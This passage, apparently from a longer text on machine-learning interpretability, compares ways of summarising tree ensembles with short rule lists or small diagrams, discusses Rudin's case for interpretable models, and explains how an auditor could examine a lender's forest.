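If the exact rule is too long to read, a shorter model can show the main pattern, though with some errors. Vidal and colleagues produce one by pruning their exact trees, removing any split that has no training examples on one side. The pruned tree still gives each training example the same class as the ensemble does, but it can give a different class to a new input that would have fallen on the empty side of a removed split.

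Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, select individual rules instead. Each path from a tree's root to a leaf or an earlier node is a candidate rule. An optimisation program picks a limited number of candidates and weights them so that their weighted sum fits the data as closely as possible. Because a rule can stop before it reaches a leaf, the program controls both the length and the number of rules.

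In the main example, the models predict household income from a survey of 4,000 people. A single tree with four rules explains 28% of the variation in income among people outside the training data. An ensemble of 500 boosted trees explains 55%, but takes 32,000 rules to write out. Ten rules extracted from this ensemble explain 50%. On a second data set, about wind, accuracy rose quickly up to 16 rules and changed little after that.

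Ten rules fit on a page, and anyone can examine them. The reader still has to do a little of the counting that a diagram avoids, by adding up the weights of all the rules that apply to an input. The percentages measure accuracy on the survey, so a reader who wants to understand the ensemble itself also needs to know how often, and where, the ten rules' predictions differ from the ensemble's.

A program can also learn a small diagram directly from data, with its size limited from the start. Khouna and colleagues used such a method, published by Florio and others in 2023, to summarise their experiments on counterfactual search. Each of 1,690 experimental set-ups gave two rows of data, one for total time and one for solver time alone, and each row was labelled with the fastest solver. They dropped one row as an outlier and trained a diagram on the other 3,379. The diagram fits on part of a page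 and shows which solver suits which kind of ensemble.

The diagram names the fastest solver for 87.79% of the rows and is wrong on about 413. The researchers measured this on the training rows, so it shows how well the diagram summarizes these experiments, not how well it would predict new ones. Someone choosing a solver can tolerate such errors because they only make the search slower. But if an auditor used a diagram this accurate to check whether a forest ever treats two similar applicants differently, the 12% it gets wrong could include every such case.

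### Training a simple model instead

In the 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use an interpretable model from the start rather than explain an opaque model with a second, simpler one. Rudin reasons that the second model must sometimes be wrong about the original, because if the two always agreed, nobody would need the original.

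An exact diagram meets this objection because it always agrees with the forest. By Rudin's reasoning, it could replace the forest. This would be a good outcome if the diagram were small, but people can't read a diagram with a million nodes any more than they can read the forest.

Rudin also disputes that opaque models are usually more accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, as in most tables of medical or financial records. For example, a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as well as the commercial COMPAS score. McTavish and colleagues, who include Rudin, cite work showing that well-optimised single trees can approach the accuracy of ensembles, and that simpler trees are competitive when outcomes are noisy.

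In Nakamura's experiments, single trees were as accurate as forests on the robot data but clearly less accurate on the waveform data. Those trees came from a standard program that picks one test at a time, so a better search might narrow the gap. The income example also suggests this, since four rules from one tree did badly but ten well-chosen rules came close to the full ensemble. However, those ten rules came from the ensemble.

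Rudin's advice is for people who are still choosing a model. An auditor usually arrives later, when a lender's forest has already refused thousands of applicants. To find out why the forest refused someone last year, the auditor needs the forest or an exact copy. A new model with ten rules might make better decisions in future, but it cannot explain past refusals. If it is as accurate as the forest, though, the auditor can ask the lender to justify keeping the forest.

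Instead of reading the whole copy, the auditor can use a program to fix some of the features and reduce the diagram to what remains. With y fixed at 7, the diagram for the three-tree forest shrinks to two tests, both on x, and shows that the class is 1 whenever x is below 5. For a lender's forest, the auditor could fix every feature of a refused applicant except income and existing debt, and see how the decision depends on those two. The smaller diagram is exact for every applicant who shares the fixed values, but it may still be too large to read if the forest has hundreds of thresholds for income and debt.
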